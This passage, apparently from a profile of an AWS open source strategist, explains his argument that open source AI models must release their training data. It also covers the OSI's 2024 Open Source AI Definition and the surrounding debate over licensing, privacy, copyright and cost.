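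Callaway has kept speaking at conferences, on licenses and other topics. On March 4, 2024, he gave a talk at FOSS Backstage called *Embracing your weird*, about building communities through play. According to the abstract, communities "are made of people, not code" and should include "intentional fun". On May 3, he gave the keynote, *Challenges facing Open Source in 2024*, at Stanford WebCamp, a free conference about the web.

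He still maintains many Fedora packages, though he says he rarely has time to sponsor new packagers. According to his Fedora contributor badges, he attended Flock, the project's annual conference, in 2023 and 2024, and SCALE in 2026. In 2024 he also joined the debate over what counts as open source AI, in which Amazon has a stake because it makes its own AI models.

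## Why does he say open source AI must include its training data?

Callaway argues that training data is part of the source of an AI model, so a model is not open source if its developer withholds the data. The OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), released in October 2024, instead requires developers to describe their training data but not to release it.

### What the definition requires

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of a huge set of numbers called weights or parameters. They usually start out random. In training, a program has the model predict the next word in a piece of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, called the training data. The finished weights determine what the model writes, but people cannot read them the way programmers read source code.

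Anyone who has the weights can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples, such as a company's support emails. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch and does not require the original data.

Many companies publish only the weights. To meet the OSAID, a developer must also publish the code used to train and run the system and provide "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Version 1.0 requires a full description of the data, including any the developer cannot share, and lists of the data that others can get, sometimes for a fee, and where to get it.

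This still excludes many well-known models. When the OSI tested a draft in 2024, it found that Pythia and OLMo, two research models with unusually thorough documentation, would pass. Llama, Mistral, Grok and Falcon would fail because their developers did not share data information, according to the OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information*.

### Is training data source code?

In a 2024 essay on LinkedIn, Callaway argued that a language model cannot exist without data. A developer can write all the training code and still have no model until that code runs on data. He concluded that the data is one of the model's source components, which open source has always required developers to provide.

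He had already made this argument to the OSI in May 2024, in *Overarching concerns with Draft v.0.0.8 and suggested modifications* (Ferraioli and Callaway, 2024), written with Julia Ferraioli, an open source AI strategist at AWS. They wrote that "data is the equivalent of source code" for AI systems, and wanted developers to release all the data used for training and fine-tuning. They also objected that the draft did not explain words such as "sufficiently", "skilled" and "substantially equivalent", and asked the OSI to certify systems so that somebody would settle the disagreements.

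Ferraioli finds it useful to compare a trained model to a compiled program, which nobody calls open source without its source code. She noted that Callaway "has issues with that comparison". His own argument depends only on data being something the model is made from.

Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director at the time, called Callaway's thinking a "mental trap". He had made a similar point on the OSI's forum, where Ferraioli had opened the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. He wrote that people should stop looking for the "source" of an AI system, because the search had been "driving us in circles", and should ask what someone needs in order to change how the system behaves.

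Maffulli's question comes from the free software definition, which describes source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes. For ordinary software, that form is the text the programmers wrote, but for a language model it depends on what someone wants to change.

Most people who adapt a model fine-tune it, so they want the weights. In LWN's *Comments on "OSI readies controversial Open AI definition"* (2024), some readers therefore argued that the weights are the preferred form for modifying a model. One called a full set of training data "useless in practice" because nobody could meaningfully review it all. Another described the weights as a compressed version of the data that loses some detail but is a much better starting point because it saves so much computing.

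But some changes are hard to make that way. Danish Contractor, a participant in the OSI thread, imagined two models trained on Wikipedia. One developer says only that the data was English Wikipedia, while the other lists every article. Two years later, some of the facts are out of date. Anyone with the list can replace the articles that have changed and retrain the model. Without a list, people can only train the first model further on newer text and hope that this overrides the outdated facts. Maffulli replied that the example was too vague to judge, since the draft also required the code that had assembled and filtered the articles.

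The training data also helps researchers study a model. If a model does well on a test, they can search the data to check whether it had seen the questions in training. Without the data, they can still test the model's behavior, but that is a much less direct way to find out.

In its post on data information, the OSI said that studying and modifying these systems "requires data, code for training and inference and model parameters", so it did not really claim that the weights were enough. Tracy Hinds, an OSI board member, went further in The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024), including "the data itself, unless it's illegal" in the preferred form. That is close to conceding Callaway's first premise. The OSI's better argument is that a requirement to publish data would do more harm than good.

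One reason is cost. Maffulli said nobody rebuilds OLMo or Pythia just to check the result, the way Linux distributions rebuild packages. A second training run would be expensive and would not produce an identical model. Thierry Carrez of the OSI board similarly said in October 2024 that rebuilding a model is not a practical goal for open source AI if only a handful of companies and governments can afford it (Brockmeier 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, LWN).

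Ferraioli "vehemently" disagreed. She thought people needed to be able to retrain models, though they might not do so now, and that a retrained model should behave the same statistically even if its weights differ. LWN readers added that people can already rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that few people had computers and compilers in the early days of open source either. I think cost is the OSI's weaker argument, because a license grants permission even to people who can't afford to act on it, just as Fedora's source code is open to people without a computer.

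### The comparison with Quake

In the comments on the LWN article, a reader addressed Callaway by name and compared AI to video games. The company behind Quake released the code of several of its games, including Quake III, under the GPL. It did not release the levels, artwork and sounds under that license, so players need their own copy of the game data or a free replacement. People still call the game engine free software. The reader asked why an AI program should be different just because some of its data is closed.

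The comparison works for the program that trains or runs a model. That program can be open source even if every model people use with it is closed. The comparison works less well for the weights, which a training program computes from the data. Quake's programmers wrote the engine themselves, and anyone can change it without the original levels. If someone releases a model and calls the whole system open source, the label covers the weights too.

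The OSI cited the GNU project, the FSF's effort to build a free operating system, as a precedent for accepting compromises in exchange for more open source tools. GNU allowed exceptions for system libraries so that free programs could run on computers with nonfree software. But the exception covers separate software that the user already has. It never let developers keep part of a free program's own source code secret, and Callaway's complaint is that the OSAID lets AI developers do this.

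### Data that nobody may share

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumors in lung scans. It publishes the code and weights and describes the scans in detail, but privacy law prevents it from releasing the scans themselves. Under the OSAID, the model can still be open source. Cassel (2024) reported in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, for The New Stack, that the OSI wanted open source AI to exist in fields like medicine.

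Callaway accepts that a developer can have good reasons to keep data secret. He does not think those reasons make the model open source. The hospital can still publish the weights for other hospitals to use, but it should call the result something else.

The FSF reached much the same conclusion. It said there could be "valid moral reasons" for withholding personal medical data. A model trained on that withheld data would be nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable" if it did a vital job, such as diagnosing disease. The FSF thus separates whether a model is good to have from what to call it, and the OSI's medical example is mostly about whether the model is good to have.

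In May 2024, Ferraioli and Callaway had offered a compromise for developers who could not legally release a dataset. These developers could instead release a high-quality synthetic dataset, made of artificial data that stands in for the original. They would have to label it as synthetic, and training on it would have to produce comparable results. The hospital could then publish artificial scans instead of real patients' scans.

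Stefano Zacchiroli, another participant, liked the idea but pointed out that "equivalent" was as vague here as in the OSI's draft. The OSI rejected the proposal as expensive and untested at scale, though it thought the approach might work in some cases. A synthetic dataset also wouldn't let anyone check what was in the original, so the proposal gave up some of the openness that Callaway and Ferraioli wanted to protect.

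Data behind a paywall is a harder case for the OSI. Callaway's example was a model trained on a licensed dataset from Reddit, the discussion site. The developer could describe the dataset perfectly, but everyone else would have to pay for a license to rebuild the model. Ferraioli cited the example and asked whether such a model was really open source. The OSI replied that it would qualify if the developer gave enough information for someone to build an equivalent model using Reddit posts from an existing public collection.

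That answer works only if a good free substitute is available. Version 1.0 then moved away from Callaway's position by accepting data that people can get "for fee". A developer of open source software could not meet the Open Source Definition by telling users where to buy the source code at whatever price a third party charges.

Copyright affects far more models than privacy does, because developers usually train language models on text from the web, and most of the people who wrote it never gave permission to republish it. The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, was public until its hosts took it down after a copyright complaint. The OSI thought it was probably legal to share in Japan, but its legal status in the United States was disputed. The OSI asked whether, if open source AI had to include its data, Pythia would be open source only in Japan, and whether it would stop being open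 source on the day of the takedown.

Callaway, posting on the forum as "spotaws", answered that the disappearance of necessary source code from a project is a serious concern "whether it is an AI system or a XML library". He is right that this can happen to any software, but it is much more likely with a large collection of other people's writing. The OSI also worried that his rule would penalize developers who were honest about their training data. It suspected that closed AI companies had trained on the same disputed material, which is much harder to prove when they keep their data secret.

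### The OLMo case

Callaway's standard is hard to apply even to OLMo, which looked like the strongest candidate for an open source language model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released OLMo along with its training data, a dataset called Dolma.

Callaway said it should fail. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, he had reviewed several models much as he used to review packages for Fedora, starting with the licenses. Falcon 2's license restricted use and had a forced advertising clause, and Llama's also restricted use. Mistral 7B had a good license, but the source code was missing. He wrote that Ai2 had released Dolma, OLMo's training data, under its ImpACT license, which had "significant use restrictions" and did not fit any definition of open data he knew.

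He thought OLMo should therefore fail even under the OSI's draft. He asked how an open source system could depend on data information if that information could describe "data you cannot use".

A participant called nick replied that Ai2 had changed Dolma's license to ODC-By, which lets people use and share a database as long as they give credit. Ferraioli accepted the correction and said that OLMo would now meet her criteria. Pythia still would not, because its data had no such license.

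Then someone in the thread pointed out that Dolma's contents carry their own terms. Part of it comes from C4, a large collection of web pages, and nobody had checked the license of every page. Ai2 can license its own work in compiling Dolma, but it cannot give away a newspaper's rights to an article in it. *On the current definition of open-source AI and the state of the data commons*, published in Interconnects, a newsletter for AI researchers, also described only some of Dolma as completely clear of copyright and privacy questions.

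So OLMo passes if a license on the collection is enough, but it fails, as would almost any model trained on ordinary web pages, if people must have permission to reuse every text in the collection. Ferraioli and Callaway had asked for "all data" to be under terms that fit the Open Source Definition, which suggests the stricter reading. But Ferraioli was willing to pass OLMo because of the new license on Dolma, so they had not fully worked out this part of the proposal.

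### How many models would be left?

A contributor to *Training data access*, another discussion on the OSI's forum, thought a strict rule would leave few open source models beyond "toy examples" and research models of limited practical use. In its FAQ, the OSI also predicted that such a rule would limit open source AI to a "tiny" niche.

Callaway accepts that fewer systems would qualify at first. If there are not enough good open datasets, he wrote in the OLMo discussion, "let's invest time and money in that instead of lowering the bar". By the end of 2024 there was some evidence that people could build such datasets. The French company Pleias released more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text that it described as permissively licensed, with records of where the text came from. The chipmaker AMD announced a series of language models with all their training details,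 though they had only one billion parameters, which was small even then. These models made it harder to claim that open-data models could not exist, but did not show that they could compete with the best.

He also warned that if the OSI makes data optional for AI, "we devalue the meaning of 'open source' in all other contexts". A company that wanted to withhold part of an ordinary program could cite the exception and ask for one too. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, had a similar fear. He told Cassel that someone might next create a "Commercial Open Source Definition" without the rights that companies find troublesome, and that each company might eventually have its own.

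The OSI thought doing nothing would be worse. Companies were already calling restricted models open source, and the European Union's AI Act exempts open source AI from some obligations, which gives them another reason to claim the label. With a definition, the OSI could at least tell them they were wrong. Callaway's prediction that software companies would use the AI definition as an excuse is plausible, but he gave no example of one doing so, and the OSI did not change its definition for software.

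### Does he speak for AWS?

Callaway and Ferraioli signed the May 2024 proposal as "AWS Open Source", and the Open Source Initiative's weekly news post, *Open Source AI Definition*, treated it as the view of the AWS Open Source team. He published the LinkedIn essay and later posts under his own name. They are best read as his own opinion, though his job is open source strategy at AWS.

Neither is good evidence of what Amazon as a whole wants. Nithya Ruff, who runs AWS's open source program office, was more conciliatory when she questioned the OSI's board the day after the release. She said not everyone agreed with the definition but there were "a lot of places where we agree", and asked how the community could move forward together.

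Callaway does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or catastrophic risks from AI. His objections to the OSAID concern what users can study, change and share. When he criticized Dolma's old license for restricting use, he was applying an ordinary open source rule. He did not discuss whether the restrictions would prevent harm.

### The dispute since version 1.0

The OSI released version 1.0 of its definition on October 28, 2024, and still left training data optional. At least 20 organizations had endorsed it, including Mozilla and SUSE. Callaway wrote on LinkedIn that the definition "damages every established understanding" of open source to apply the name to a "bigger tent" of things, and that he was "deeply disappointed". That seems to be his last public statement on the definition.

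Sayeed Choudhury of the OSI's board called the OSAID "a stable definition, but it's not permanent". The OSI does not appear to have revised it by December 2026. About a year after the release, Maffulli's *Data is the key to Open Source AI* still presented the definition as the result of a process with more than 100 participants from 27 countries.

The OSI has instead worked on the supply of data. In January 2025 it supported a white paper from the research group Open Future. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) called for a move beyond open data to "data commons" (shared collections with rules for looking after them) and for involving more people than AI developers and dataset creators. The proposal addresses the shortage that Callaway wanted people to spend money on fixing. But it does not require developers to release anything, and a commons that limits who may use its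 data would not meet the standard that he and Ferraioli proposed.

On December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026) introduced its own large model, Ergo, for programming and other long tasks, calling it "a fully open-weights model". Anyone can download the weights, but Amazon does not appear to have released the training data. The weights come under Amazon's own license, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, described as generous but not open source, so the license would probably keep Ergo from meeting the OSAID whatever Amazon disclosed about the data. Callaway does not appear to have commented on Ergo.
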